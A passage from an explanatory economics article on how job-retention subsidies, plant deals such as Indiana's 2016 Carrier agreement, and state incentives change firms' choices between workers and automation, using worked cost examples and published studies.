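# Do job-retention subsidies and plant deals speed up automation investment?

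## How firms choose between workers and machines

A job-retention subsidy is public money paid to an employer on condition that it keeps workers on the payroll. A plant deal is an agreement in which a government gives one firm money or tax relief to keep or expand a particular site, as Indiana did in 2016 for Carrier's furnace factory. Governments also use tax credits, tariffs and limits on dismissal to preserve jobs. Each of these policies changes what a firm pays for a worker or for a machine. For example, a factory might employ one person to load metal parts into a press, a task that a robot could do. If the government pays part of that person's wage, the factory saves less by buying the robot. If the government helps the factory modernize so that the site stays open, the money may well pay for the robot. These policies can therefore slow or speed up automation (the use of machines or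 software for a task that workers did before), depending on which cost they change and by how much.

### What a machine costs in a year

A wage comes due every month and a machine's price comes due once, so a firm has to put them in the same units before it can compare them. Economists do this by turning the price into a yearly figure, the user cost of capital:

user cost of capital = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate)

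Interest is what the firm pays a lender, or the return it gives up by putting its own money into the machine. Depreciation is the share of its value that the machine loses each year through wear and age. The firm also pays for electricity, maintenance and other running costs. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson published the standard treatment of these costs in 1967. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, a short online exposition, presents a version with terms for taxes and an investment credit.

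Depreciation often matters more than interest, and it varies widely. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, assumes that metalworking machinery loses about 8% of its value a year at firms that make machinery and 14% at firms that make motor vehicles. It assumes 33% for custom software and 55% for off-the-shelf software. A firm that borrows at 5% and will spend $60,000 a year on capital can pay $400,000 for a machine that loses 10% a year, but only about $158,000 for custom software and $100,000 for off-the-shelf software. Software therefore needs a much lower purchase price than a machine to do the same job at the same yearly cost.

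These rates are rough. BEA staff set the service lives of software by judgment in 1999 because studies were lacking, and many of the equipment rates come from work Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff did around 1980. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics article, Statistics Canada has since found faster depreciation in Canadian sales of used assets, especially for structures. If American machines also lose value faster than the official tables assume, they cost more per year than a firm using those tables would estimate.

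### What a worker costs in a year

A firm considering a machine should compare its cost with the expected cost of labor, which is wages, payroll taxes and benefits, less any subsidy, plus the likely future cost of dismissal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the average for private employers in June 2026 at $46.89 per hour worked, of which 70% was wages and 30% benefits. A full-time worker cost $54.00 an hour, or about $112,000 for a 2,080-hour year. In leisure and hospitality, a full-time worker cost $27.95 an hour, or about $58,000 a year.

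Dismissal costs are harder to see. A firm that may one day owe severance pay, or have to defend a dismissal in court, takes on an expected cost when it hires a worker. That cost depends on the size of the bill and how likely the firm is to pay it.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up. A machine costs $400,000. At 5% interest and 10% depreciation, its user cost is $60,000 a year, and power and upkeep add $8,000, for a total of $68,000. The machine does the work of one person, who costs the firm $65,000 a year, so the firm keeps the worker.

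The decision is close, though. If interest fell by one point, to 4%, the machine would cost $64,000 and the firm would buy it. If the machine wore out at 14% a year, it would cost $84,000 and the firm would keep the worker. A machine that did the work of two people would replace $130,000 of labor, so the firm would clearly buy it. Real firms have many tasks, and the gap between the cost of labor and the cost of a machine is large for some and small for others. A modest policy can change the decision only for tasks where the gap is small.

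Now the government offers a 10% investment credit, which gives the firm back $40,000 of the price. The user cost falls to 15% of $360,000, or $54,000, and running costs bring the machine's total to $62,000 a year. The firm automates, even though neither the machine's performance nor the worker's has changed.

Consider a firm whose worker costs $65,000 a year and could be replaced by a machine costing $68,000 a year, or less than $65,000 with a government credit. If another part of the government pays the firm $5,000 a year to retain the worker, the worker costs $60,000 and stays. The government is then offering to help buy the machine while paying the firm not to buy it. Without the credit, the firm would have kept the worker anyway, and the $5,000 would only have made the job a little safer if lower interest rates reduced the cost of the machine. Economists call what would have happened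 without a policy the counterfactual, and much of the dispute over job subsidies is about how often the subsidized jobs would have stayed anyway.

Dismissal rules are less straightforward. If the firm gets the 10% credit but no retention subsidy, and a law makes it cost $40,000 to dismiss someone, replacing the current worker with the machine adds $40,000 to the upfront cost. The firm can spread this in the same way as the purchase price, at 15% a year, which comes to $6,000 a year. The machine now costs $68,000 a year and the worker $65,000, so the firm keeps the worker.

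Now suppose there is no credit and the firm is filling a new position. The dismissal law that protects its present staff also discourages it from hiring. The firm doesn't know whether the new hire will work out or whether orders will hold up, and it guesses that in any year there is a 10% chance it will have to dismiss this person. That raises the expected cost of labor by $4,000 a year, to $69,000. The machine costs $68,000, so the firm buys it. Without the dismissal law, it would have hired someone at $65,000.

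This protection assumes that the firm sees no other reason it might ever dismiss the present worker. If that worker also had a 10% yearly risk of dismissal, keeping them would cost $69,000, so the firm would pay the $40,000 and install the machine. A rule like this therefore most helps people whose jobs were already fairly secure.

Economists have long studied how the two effects balance across a whole economy. Bentolila and Bertola (1990), in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, modeled employers who must pay to dismiss people and found that the cost holds back firing more than hiring, so average employment rises slightly over the long run. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026), a European Commission working paper, reports from survey data across rich countries that AI adoption is lower where dismissal law is stricter. This fits the protective side of the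 example, but it is an association between countries, and those with strict dismissal law differ from the others in many other ways.

### Substitution and scale

The example holds output fixed, with either a person or a machine doing one job at one station. In practice, a firm whose costs fall can cut its price, sell more and need more machines and workers. Economists therefore split the effect of cheaper machines into two parts. The substitution effect is the shift toward machines, at a given output, when they become cheaper relative to workers. The scale effect is the extra hiring that follows when lower costs let the firm produce and sell more. A subsidy for machines can raise employment at the firm that receives it if the scale effect is larger than the substitution effect.

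Acemoglu et al. (2025) compared Dutch firms that adopted robots with similar firms that did not, and found that the adopters' output was about 15% higher and their employment 4% higher. If adopters had kept using the same number of workers per unit of output, their employment would also have been about 15% higher. Labor's share of the adopters' income fell by about 5 percentage points. The robots may not have caused these differences, because firms that expect to grow are also the most likely to buy robots.

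The strength of the substitution effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much firms change their mix of machines and workers when relative costs change. If wages rise 1% relative to the yearly cost of capital and firms then use 0.5% more capital per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity is zero, a firm uses machines and workers in fixed proportions whatever they cost, such as one driver per truck. Economists call capital and labor gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

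Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, put the two effects into one formula. In words:

change in labor demand = capital's share of costs × (elasticity of substitution − elasticity of product demand) × change in the cost of capital

The elasticity of product demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the firm cuts its price by 1%. When the cost of capital falls, labor demand rises if this elasticity is higher than the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the firm swaps workers for machines. At a plant where capital makes up 20% of costs and a 1% price cut raises sales by 3.5%, a 10% fall in the cost of capital raises labor demand by 6.4% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3. It lowers labor demand by 0.6% if the elasticity of substitution is 3.8. If a 1% price cut raises sales by only 2%, labor demand falls by 3.6% when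 the elasticity of substitution is 3.8.

Curtis and colleagues used the formula on American manufacturing plants that benefited from bonus depreciation, a tax rule that lets firms deduct much or all of an equipment purchase in the first year. They attribute about 90% of the resulting rise in production jobs to the scale effect. The finding covers only the plants that got the larger tax break, and these may have grown by taking customers from other plants. They cite earlier research in which robots reduced employment across a local area because automating firms won market share from rivals that used more workers.

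### Why the estimates disagree

The values 0.3 and 3.8 in that calculation are real estimates, and the gap between them is the main reason economists have no settled answer on how a machine subsidy will affect jobs.

The low estimate comes from *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), which collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9. But researchers are more likely to report results that are positive and statistically significant, which pushes the published average up. Correcting for that alone lowered the average to 0.5. When Gechert and colleagues also gave more weight to studies with better methods, the estimate fell to 0.3, and they consider values up to 0.6 plausible.

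The high estimate comes from China. In *The Future of Labor*, Cheng, Drozd and colleagues (2021) used a survey of 1,618 manufacturers and compared cities and industries where local governments subsidized robots and computer-controlled machine tools at different rates. These differences changed the price of automation for reasons largely outside any one firm's control, so Cheng and colleagues could see how firms responded to the price itself. Among firms that were automating, the elasticity of substitution between automation equipment and labor was 3.8, and between 3 and 4.5 under other specifications.

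Both can be right because they measure different things. Most studies count all of a firm's capital together, from buildings to forklifts, and much of that equipment needs someone to run it. Cheng and colleagues looked only at machines that do a task by themselves. Their example is nailing two pieces of material together, which a worker can do with a hammer or a hammering robot can do alone. A better hammer is capital deepening, which means more or better equipment per worker, whether or not any task passes from workers to machines. The robot is automation because it takes over the task. Their figure also describes firms that were already automating, so it would overstate the response of a typical factory.

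Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, model production as a list of tasks, ordered from those where machines have the greatest advantage over people to those where they have the least. For each task, the firm divides the yearly cost of a machine by the amount of work it does, does the same for a worker, and picks whichever is cheaper per unit of work. Machines therefore do every task up to some point on the list, and people do the rest.

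Cheaper capital has two effects in this model. Firms use more and better machines on the tasks that machines already do, which helps workers because output grows and the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Cheaper capital can also push the threshold further along the list, and workers lose the tasks it passes. Because the threshold can move, total substitution is greater than if every task stayed where it was, which is part of why studies that hold tasks fixed get different answers from studies that let them shift.

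When a task is right at the threshold, the firm is almost indifferent between the worker and the machine. Automating the task saves the firm very little, but the worker loses all of it. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation". The investment credit in the invented example produces a clear case of it. The firm saves $3,000 a year by switching, which is too little to cut prices noticeably or hire anyone, so there is hardly any scale effect to offset the lost job. Without the credit, which is worth $6,000 a year to the firm, loading the press by machine would cost $3,000 a year more than loading it by hand. A machine that cost $30,000 a year would displace the same worker but save the firm $35,000, and the firm might use some of that to cut prices and sell more.

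The evidence on AI is even more limited. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labor markets in developing countries, cheaper AI leads firms to replace workers if the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal employees is above 1. The estimates it uses are for traditional capital, as the paper acknowledges. An AI system that finishes a task without help seems closer to the hammering robot, and one that drafts text for a person to correct seems closer to the hammer, but this analogy can't replace a measurement.

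### What each policy does to the comparison

Most policies that governments use to protect jobs change the cost of either the worker or the machine in the hypothetical firm's comparison. A payroll subsidy lowers the cost of the worker, as the $5,000 did, and an equipment tax break lowers the cost of the machine, as the credit did. A minimum wage that raised the worker's yearly cost by more than $3,000 would lead the firm to choose the machine.

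Plant deals are harder to classify because their effects depend on the terms. Money for new equipment acts as an investment credit. A fixed sum for keeping the site open may decide whether the site survives, but it leaves the choice between workers and machines at $68,000 against $65,000. Many deals also set a headcount floor, the minimum number of jobs a firm must keep to receive or retain a subsidy. If going one job below the floor would cost the firm its subsidy, that job becomes very expensive to automate, but jobs above the floor don't have this protection.

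A tariff can favor both workers and machines. It makes competing imports more expensive, so domestic plants can sell more, and this scale effect favors hiring. If the tariff also covers imported machinery, and the seller passes on the full 10%, the $400,000 machine costs $440,000 and its yearly cost rises to $74,000, which favors the worker. But when production moves home from a low-wage country, labor costs more, so the firm has more reason to build the new plant around machines.

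| Instrument | Cost it changes | Direction theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Plant deal | User cost of capital, if the money pays for equipment; cost of cutting jobs, if there is a headcount floor | Faster automation with equipment money; slower automation of jobs the floor covers; no change in the machine-or-worker choice from a fixed sum for staying open |
| Payroll subsidy | Lowers the expected cost of labor | Slower automation and more hiring, where the job was at risk |
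| Equipment tax break | Lowers the user cost of capital | Faster automation; total jobs at the firm rise only if the scale effect is larger than the substitution effect |
| Wage floor | Raises the expected cost of labor for low-paid workers | Faster automation of low-paid tasks |
| Dismissal rule | Raises the cost of replacing present staff and the expected cost of new hires | Slower automation of jobs people already hold; faster automation in place of new hiring |
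| Tariff | Raises the price of competing imports and sometimes of imported machines | More domestic output; effect on the machine-or-worker choice uncertain |

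## The Carrier deal and other plant agreements

In February 2016, Carrier, a maker of furnaces and air conditioners then owned by United Technologies, announced that it would stop production at its Indianapolis plant and move 1,400 jobs to Monterrey, Mexico. Donald Trump made the plant a theme of his presidential campaign. Three weeks after he won, he and Mike Pence, the vice president-elect and governor of Indiana, announced that Carrier would keep making furnaces there. A few days later, the head of United Technologies said on television that the plant would automate.

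### What Indiana offered

The state offered up to $7 million in three parts. IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper, reported that $5 million would come as tax credits for keeping jobs, at $500,000 a year for ten years. Another $1 million would help pay for training. Carrier would also get back 7% of its planned $16 million investment in the plant, up to $1 million. Under the job credits, the employer gets back part of the state income tax it withholds from workers' pay, according to Inside INdiana Business' *More Details on Carrier Deal, Indiana’s Offer*.

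To collect all the job credits, Carrier had to keep 1,069 jobs in Indianapolis for 12 years, ten to claim the credits and two more to stay in compliance. According to IBJ's report on the state board's vote in March 2017, 800 of these were furnace jobs that Carrier had planned to move, and the other 269 were research and headquarters jobs that it had always planned to keep. Carrier still moved its fan coil production and about 600 jobs to Mexico, and its parent still closed a plant in Huntington, Indiana, that employed 700.

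The Indiana Economic Development Corporation's *Skills Enhancement Fund (SEF) Grant Agreement*, which is public, set the terms for the training money. Carrier had to keep at least 1,069 full-time employees who were Indiana residents at the site, and the parties expected no new jobs. Any full-time job counted toward the minimum, so Carrier could replace an assembler with a machine and hire an engineer without coming closer to a breach. If it closed the site before the end of 2023, it had to repay the grant. If it fell short on jobs, the state could demand repayment with interest or waive it for several reasons, including "unforeseen industry trends".

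### What the chief executive forecast and what Carrier installed

Greg Hayes, the chief executive of United Technologies, told CNBC that the $16 million would help automate the plant and lower its costs, though not to the Mexican level, according to Fortune's *Carrier Boss Says Trump Offered No ‘Quid Pro Quo’* (2016). *Carrier CEO*, from the Indianapolis public broadcaster WFYI, quotes the interview's best-known line: "what that ultimately means is there will be fewer jobs." Carrier had not yet spent the money, and the reports of the interview give no number or date for the job losses. The headline of The Week's *Those Carrier jobs Donald Trump saved?* nonetheless said that robots would soon do the work.

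The next year's job cuts came from moving work to Mexico. In May 2017 Carrier notified the state that it would lay off 632 people in fan coil production (WFYI, 2017). It let nearly 340 people go that July and announced another 215 layoffs in January 2018, which left about 1,100 workers, according to *Carrier Factory ‘Saved’ By Donald Trump to Lay Off 200 More Workers* (Bach, 2018). A Carrier spokesman had said that automation would not replace the lines going to Mexico, so these layoffs can't have fulfilled Hayes's forecast, though they are sometimes read that way.

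In July 2018 Carrier called back more than 120 of the workers it had laid off, for an unknown length of time, according to WFYI's *Carrier Plant Rehires Over 120 Former Workers, For Unknown Time* (2018). Carrier also said that year that it had added a gas furnace line, but many workers still expected the plant to close, according to Industrial Equipment News. In June 2020 the union counted about 700 jobs at the plant, roughly the number at risk when Trump intervened. Marketplace's *Has Trump kept his promises to U.S. manufacturing and Carrier?* (2020) found that by that November sales were up and Carrier had rehired many workers.

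According to state records through 2021, cited by WRTV's *Fact Check Friday*, Carrier had kept the 1,069 jobs, invested more than $16 million and earned more than $3.8 million of the $7 million. WRTV gives December 2025 as the end of the deal. The 12 years reported by IBJ would run past that, presumably because of the two extra years of compliance. The plant was still making furnaces in January 2026.

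Less is documented about the equipment. PolitiFact's *Fewer jobs, but plant remains open* reported that Carrier put its total investment at $26 million, some of it for additional product lines, and predicted that part of the spending would later reduce the number of line workers. Carrier told WRTV that the work consisted of facility upgrades, process improvements and new equipment. A new furnace line adds capacity and may need more people, and better tools for the same assemblers would be capital deepening rather than automation. Carrier's descriptions don't name any task that a machine took over.

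The plant certainly had robots later. Rauworth's *Carrier hosts HVAC career introduction for local highschoolers* described a school visit, apparently in October 2024, to a factory that had robots and made over a million furnaces a year. In the Times-Enterprise's *Factory workers quitting in droves*, a worker named Glenn said a machine at his Carrier factory had displaced him to another position, which pushed a younger colleague into a lower-paid role. Carrier has several factories, so his account is weak evidence about Indianapolis. It does show that automation can be hard to detect in a headcount, since nobody in the story lost a job.

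Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University in Indiana, told WBUR (2018) that automation does not necessarily mean fewer hires but does require workers with very different skills. Carrier's *2nd Shift* (2026), an advertisement for one of its Indianapolis openings, is consistent with this. It is for electricians with at least three years' experience of working from wiring diagrams, who would maintain production equipment from 5 pm to 3:30 am.

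The budget also limits how many jobs machines could have replaced. At $400,000 each, the price of the hypothetical machine in the previous section, $16 million buys 40 machines. If each replaced one person on each of two shifts, they would displace 80 people, about a tenth of the 800 furnace jobs. Actual spending was higher, but some of it went on buildings and new lines. A rise in demand for furnaces could easily offset a loss of that size in a given year. Hayes may have been right that each furnace would need less labor, even though total employment at the site did not fall below the floor in the years the state records cover.

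### A subsidy of $655 per job per year

Spread over ten years and 1,069 jobs, $7 million comes to about $655 per job per year, or 31 cents an hour for a full-time worker. Indiana officials instead quoted the ten-year total of $6,548 per job and compared it with an average of $10,050 in earlier retention deals.

Fortune's *Here’s How Much Indiana Is Paying to Keep 1,000 Carrier Jobs* (2016) reported that the jobs paid $30.91 an hour on average, but that average includes headquarters staff. The New York Times (2016) interviewed an assembler who earned $21.22 an hour after 14 years on the line. That is about $44,000 a year, or about $63,000 with benefits if they make up 30% of total compensation, as they do for the average private employer. The subsidy is worth about 1% of that cost, so it would keep a person at a station only if the machine would save no more than a few hundred dollars a year.

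The three parts of the package also have conflicting effects on automation. In the invented factory, the worker costs $65,000 a year and the machine $68,000. Indiana's job credit alone, $468 per job per year, lowers the cost of the worker to about $64,500. The 7% equipment credit takes $28,000 off the price of the machine, lowering its yearly cost to $63,800, so the factory buys it. The equipment credit is capped at $1 million, and Carrier spent well past the amount needed to reach that cap, so its last purchases got no help from Indiana.

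The headcount floor deters small cuts more than one would expect from the $655 figure. Suppose Carrier would lose the whole $500,000 for the year if it fell below 1,069 jobs, and each machine replaced one worker and saved $3,000 a year. If Carrier were exactly at the floor, replacing 100 people would save $300,000 and cost $500,000, so it would hold off. Replacing 200 people would save $600,000, so it would go ahead. A floor with a fixed penalty therefore discourages a firm from automating a few jobs much more than from automating many.

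### Move, stay with workers, or stay with machines

Even if $655 a year is too little to change a firm's choice between a worker and a machine, a plant deal could still lead to automation by ruling out a move abroad. Carrier could make furnaces in Monterrey, in Indianapolis with its present workers, or in Indianapolis with more machines. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one station costs $45,000 a year in Monterrey including freight, $62,000 in Indianapolis with a machine and $65,000 in Indianapolis with a worker. Without a deal, the firm moves. If a deal rules out moving, the firm buys the machine because it is the next cheapest option, even though the deal hasn't changed the cost of the machine or the worker.

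The outcome depends on which option is second-cheapest. If the machine cost $68,000, the same deal would keep the worker. A real plant has hundreds of stations, and the cost ranking will differ among them, so a plant that stays will probably keep people at some and automate others.

The low Mexican wage explains why Carrier wanted to leave Indianapolis, but not why it would automate a plant it was keeping there. Once the plant is staying, Carrier is choosing between a robot and a worker in Indianapolis, and the wage in Monterrey doesn't affect that choice. Hayes more or less said the Mexican wage pushed Carrier toward robots when he talked about staying competitive.

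The three-option argument leaves open why Carrier had not bought machines before 2016 if they were already cheaper than Indianapolis workers. One possible answer is that a firm does not put long-lived equipment into a plant it expects to leave. If the $400,000 machine is built for one line and will be worthless when the line closes in three years, the firm has to recover a third of the price each year, and the machine costs about $161,000 a year instead of $68,000. A commitment to stay for ten years removes that extra cost. A plant deal could therefore speed up automation by settling where the plant will be, even if it included no money for equipment.

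### Did the deal cause the automation?

The answer depends on what Carrier would otherwise have done, and there are at least three candidates.

One possibility is that the plant would have closed without the deal. Jim Schellinger, Indiana's secretary of commerce, said this was easy to substantiate because Carrier was putting the final touches on a $52 million plant in Monterrey. If the plant would have closed, the deal did lead to whatever automation followed, because there would otherwise have been no plant to automate. The deal also kept roughly 800 furnace jobs in Indianapolis, minus those lost to automation. If the rough figure of 80 lost jobs is close to right, the deal saved about 720.

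Another possibility is that Carrier would have stayed without the money. Indiana's payments look small beside the wages Carrier could save by moving to Monterrey. Workers there typically earned about $19 a day, according to The New York Times, while the assembler in Indianapolis earned about $170 for eight hours. Over 250 working days and the 730 union jobs that the deal kept, the difference is more than $27 million a year, against $700,000 a year from Indiana. Freight, productivity and the cost of moving would narrow the gap, but are unlikely to shrink it to $700,000. Carrier said the incentives played a big role, but a company about to collect public money has reason to say so. Hayes gave CNBC other reasons. About 10% of the group's revenue came from the federal government, and it hoped for lower taxes and lighter regulation. Trump had also threatened a 35% tax on companies that moved jobs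 abroad. Hayes denied any quid pro quo.

If those considerations were decisive, Indiana's $7 million had very little effect, and Carrier would have automated at nearly the same pace without it. The political pressure would still have ruled out moving, so the three-option argument would apply to the pressure and not to the subsidy. People who say that "the deal" caused the automation often don't distinguish the subsidy from the pressure.

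The last possibility is that Carrier would have automated sooner if it had never planned to leave. In 2013 the federal government selected the same plant for a $5.1 million tax credit to expand production of its high-efficiency furnaces, according to Good Jobs First's *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry*. That was five times the most Indiana offered for equipment in 2016. The later investment may only have brought the plant to where it would have been if Carrier had never thought of leaving, even though it looks like an acceleration when measured from 2016. Distinguishing the two would require year-by-year records of the plant's equipment purchases, starting before 2013.

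Closure seems the most likely of the three, because Carrier had already built the other plant. This suggests that keeping the plant in Indianapolis made automation there possible, and that the subsidy itself did little to encourage or prevent it.

### Foxconn in Wisconsin and Boeing in Washington

In 2017 Wisconsin made a far larger offer to Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones. Foxconn planned a $10 billion factory for liquid-crystal screens with up to 13,000 jobs. The state promised up to $2.85 billion in tax credits over 15 years, or about $14,600 per job per year, some 22 times Carrier's figure. It would refund 17% of eligible payroll and 15% of capital spending. In the invented factory, if wages are 70% of labor costs, the payroll credit lowers the worker's cost from $65,000 to about $57,300, and the capital credit lowers the machine's from $68,000 to $59,000. The worker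 is still cheaper, by about $1,700 instead of $3,000, so Wisconsin would have spent heavily on both credits while barely changing the choice between worker and machine.

Foxconn never built that factory. In 2018 it switched to a smaller design, and its executive Louis Woo said that about nine in ten employees would be engineers and other "knowledge workers", with few people on assembly lines. In 2020 the state refused to pay credits because the project no longer matched the contract. Under a new agreement signed in 2021, Foxconn could receive up to $80 million in credits for creating 1,454 jobs and investing $672 million. Because the state paid only for results, it avoided most of the cost of the original promise. Local governments had no such protection and had already spent heavily on land and roads. Most of the missing 11,500 jobs were planned for the original factory, so the total does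 not measure jobs lost to automation.

Washington State's agreement with Boeing set no minimum number of jobs. In November 2013 the legislature extended tax breaks for aerospace companies from 2024 to 2040, at an estimated cost of $8.7 billion, on condition that Boeing assemble its new 777X airliner and the plane's wings in the state. Boeing met that condition and kept the tax break, even though its employment in Washington fell from about 82,000 at the end of 2013 to about 66,000 four years later. Automation is one possible reason for the fall, but Boeing also moved engineering work to other states and cut costs across the company.

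Boeing's experience with robots is a useful check on Hayes's forecast. At its factory in Everett, Boeing built a wing plant where machines lay down the carbon fiber. It also installed robots to fasten the fuselage of the 777, had years of trouble with them, and in 2019 gave much of the work back to mechanics with simpler tools. An executive's announcement that a plant will automate is decent evidence of what the company intends, but weaker evidence of how many tasks the machines will end up doing.

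In 2020 the legislature repealed the main tax break, with Boeing's support, to settle a trade dispute with the European Union. Later that year Boeing decided to move all assembly of another airliner, the 787, to South Carolina. The timing alone doesn't show that the tax break had kept the work from moving, because airlines had almost stopped ordering planes during the pandemic and Boeing already had a 787 line in South Carolina.

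No one can observe how many workers or robots these plants would have had without a deal. Carrier, for example, had no second plant that faced the same furnace market and Mexican wages without an agreement. The cases are also unusual. Reporters followed Carrier because a presidential candidate did, and Foxconn because its promise was so large, but a firm that took a subsidy and bought a few robots drew no coverage. Even a complete record of one plant would miss any jobs lost at its rivals. Statistical studies that compare many subsidized plants with similar unsubsidized ones can address some of these problems, though they usually have much less detail on what each firm bought.

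## State incentive packages that pay for investment or for jobs

State and local governments sign many plant deals that never make national news, and most of these deals bundle several kinds of aid. Some of the aid makes machines cheaper and some makes workers cheaper. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, a Michigan organization that studies employment, puts the total at about $50 billion a year. Nonprofit Quarterly gives his breakdown:

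| Type of aid | Billions of dollars a year | Cost it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Job creation credits | 19 | Workers, but only those the firm adds |
| Property-tax abatements | 14 | Land and buildings, and machines where the local tax covers equipment |
| Investment tax credits | 7 | Machines and buildings |
| Research credits | 7 | Research, including researchers' pay |
| Services to firms | 3 | Depends on the service |

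Job credits total $19 billion, about the same as the $21 billion in aid for property and equipment. Large packages often add cash grants, free land, training money and cheap loans.

A low-interest state loan can make a machine cheaper than a worker. In the invented factory, a worker costs $65,000 a year and a $400,000 machine costs $68,000 a year with a loan at 5%. If the state lends at 3%, the machine costs $60,000 a year and the factory buys it. A property-tax abatement, which excuses a firm from local property tax for some years, also favors the machine if the tax covers equipment. If the tax covers only land and buildings, the abatement makes the site cheaper to keep but doesn't affect the choice between worker and machine. Training money lowers the cost of hiring, although a firm may use it to teach people to run machines that replaced other workers.

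*Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar 2020) itemizes the $558 million that Tennessee offered Volkswagen in 2008 for a car plant in Chattanooga. The company promised 2,000 jobs and almost $1 billion of investment. It got land worth $81 million, local property-tax abatements worth $200 million over 30 years, and another $200 million in state credits for jobs and investment together. The package also included $30 million for training and about $47 million for roads and rail. Half the money went to property, and only the training money, about a twentieth of the total, clearly went to workers. Even Tennessee's standard job credit, $4,500 per job, required a firm to invest $1 million and hire ten people.

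### The average large deal

Volkswagen's package is one of 543 deals from 2002 to 2017, each worth more than $5 million, that Slattery collected from a subsidy database, a trade magazine and press reports. The average subsidy was $178 million (the figure in the article's table; its text gives $160 million), in return for promises of about 1,500 jobs and $758 million of investment. This comes to $120,000 per job, about 18 times what Indiana offered Carrier per job, or $12,000 a year over ten years.

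With sums this large, whether a state pays for jobs or for investment can determine whether a factory automates. If the invented factory got $12,000 a year for each job, its worker would cost $53,000 and the machine $68,000, so it would keep the worker. If it got the same average subsidy as an investment credit, the credit would cover about 24% of the machine's price. The machine would then cost $53,600 and the worker $65,000, so the factory would buy the machine.

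Subsidies per promised job varied widely by industry, averaging about $957,000 for basic chemical plants and $35,000 for financial firms. Chemical plants need a lot of equipment and few workers wherever they are, and the average subsidized one promised only 196 jobs, so the high figure doesn't mean that the subsidies replaced workers with machines.

Slattery and Zidar compared counties that won a plant with the runners-up. After the deal, the winners had about 1,500 more jobs in the plant's own industry, close to the number firms typically promised. Slattery and Zidar found no clear gain in other industries, total county employment, or the share of residents with jobs. For Chattanooga, the state had forecast 14,000 jobs in all, but vehicle manufacturing in the county grew by about 2,750 jobs, and any wider effect was hard to detect.

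This method measures what a county gains by getting a plant, not what the subsidy achieved. It counts the plant's 1,500 jobs as a gain even if the plant would have come anyway. It also can't show whether the plant would have employed more people with a different kind of subsidy.

Earlier, more encouraging research by Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2010) found that a large new plant made other factories in the winning county considerably more productive. They studied large investments, while Slattery and Zidar studied large subsidies. When Slattery and Zidar applied their own method to the earlier sample, they also found wider gains, so they attribute the disagreement to the choice of deals. They conclude that subsidies have become less closely tied to investment as states have given more of them. If so, the link between subsidies and automation may also be weaker, because a subsidy that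 doesn't depend on investment doesn't reduce the cost of buying another machine.

### Patrick's study of capital per worker

If aid encourages firms to use machines in place of people, capital per worker should rise where governments can give more aid. Patrick (2015), in *Jobless Capital?*, looked for this pattern in American counties. She studied non-tax aid, such as cash grants, cheap loans, and free land and buildings. She had found that this aid was worth 1.7 times as much as the tax breaks in the largest deals of 1985 to 2000.

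Patrick measured how much aid each state's constitution allows. Spending would be a misleading measure, because a state may spend more when its economy is weak or when it has money to spare. Many states wrote limits on aid to private companies into their constitutions in the nineteenth century, after losing money on railroads and canals. Patrick scored the clauses on lending public credit, giving away public money and owning shares in companies, separately for state and local governments, and added up the six scores. A higher total means more freedom to give aid.

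Georgia scores 50 and neighboring Tennessee 109. A Georgia development authority that buys equipment for a company with state money must keep ownership and lease it to the company, while a Tennessee authority can give the equipment away. More than a third of states changed their constitutions during the study period, often after a referendum, but a single county's economy is unlikely to have caused such a change.

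Patrick followed counties in the lower 48 states at five-year intervals, with data on factory investment from 1982 to 1997. She related changes in investment and employment to the index, controlling for wages, taxes, public spending, industry mix and national trends.

Counties with looser rules had more factory investment, both in total and per worker. In metropolitan areas that straddle a state line, investment per worker was $247 higher for each standard deviation of the index, or about 6% of the average there. In urban counties, the same difference in the index meant about five fewer jobs per square mile. Factories made up a larger share of businesses and wholesalers a smaller share, and the average factory employed fewer people. An earlier study by the same author found that looser rules reduced employment in rural counties and had no clear effect elsewhere.

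Patrick also compared only counties on either side of a state border. Investment per worker was still higher, and jobs per square mile lower, on the side with looser rules. But total factory investment in rural counties no longer showed an increase. The effect also did not rise steadily with the index. Counties in its third quarter had $605 more investment per factory worker than those in the most restrictive quarter, but counties in the loosest quarter had only $280 more. Returns may diminish, or very generous aid may make firms worry about the state's finances.

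Her model has two mechanisms that could produce these results. One is the substitution effect:

workers per unit of equipment = constant × (1 − subsidy rate) × price of equipment ÷ wage

She assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a 10% subsidy leads a firm to use 10% fewer workers per unit of equipment. The reduction would be about 3% with the estimate of 0.3 for capital in general, and about 33% with the estimate of 3.8 for automation equipment. The other mechanism works through land. A capital subsidy is worth most to businesses that use a lot of capital, so they can outbid others for sites. A county can then end up with more capital per worker even if no existing business has replaced any workers.

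Patrick's result is good evidence that this kind of aid leads to capital deepening, but weaker evidence that it leads to automation. Her investment figures combine equipment with land and buildings. A free building raises capital per worker, but in her model it doesn't change the number of workers per machine. The index measures the aid governments were allowed to give rather than the aid they gave, and it leaves out tax credits. The data end in 1997, so they provide little evidence about modern robots or software.

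### Jobs at subsidized sites

Donegan, Lester and Lowe (2018), in *Striking a Balance*, studied about 2,500 deals from 1995 to 2010 in which the firm promised to add or keep at least 100 jobs. They matched each subsidized site with up to five unsubsidized sites in the same state, industry and size class. After the deal, employment at the subsidized sites was 3.7% lower relative to the matched sites.

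Employment was 7% to 8% higher at sites with fewer than 250 workers, about 5% lower at sites with 250 to 1,000, and about 44% lower at sites with more than 1,000. The loss at the largest sites was concentrated in states that did not balance their spending between recruiting companies and supporting local ones. In states that did, the employment difference at these sites was too small to distinguish from chance.

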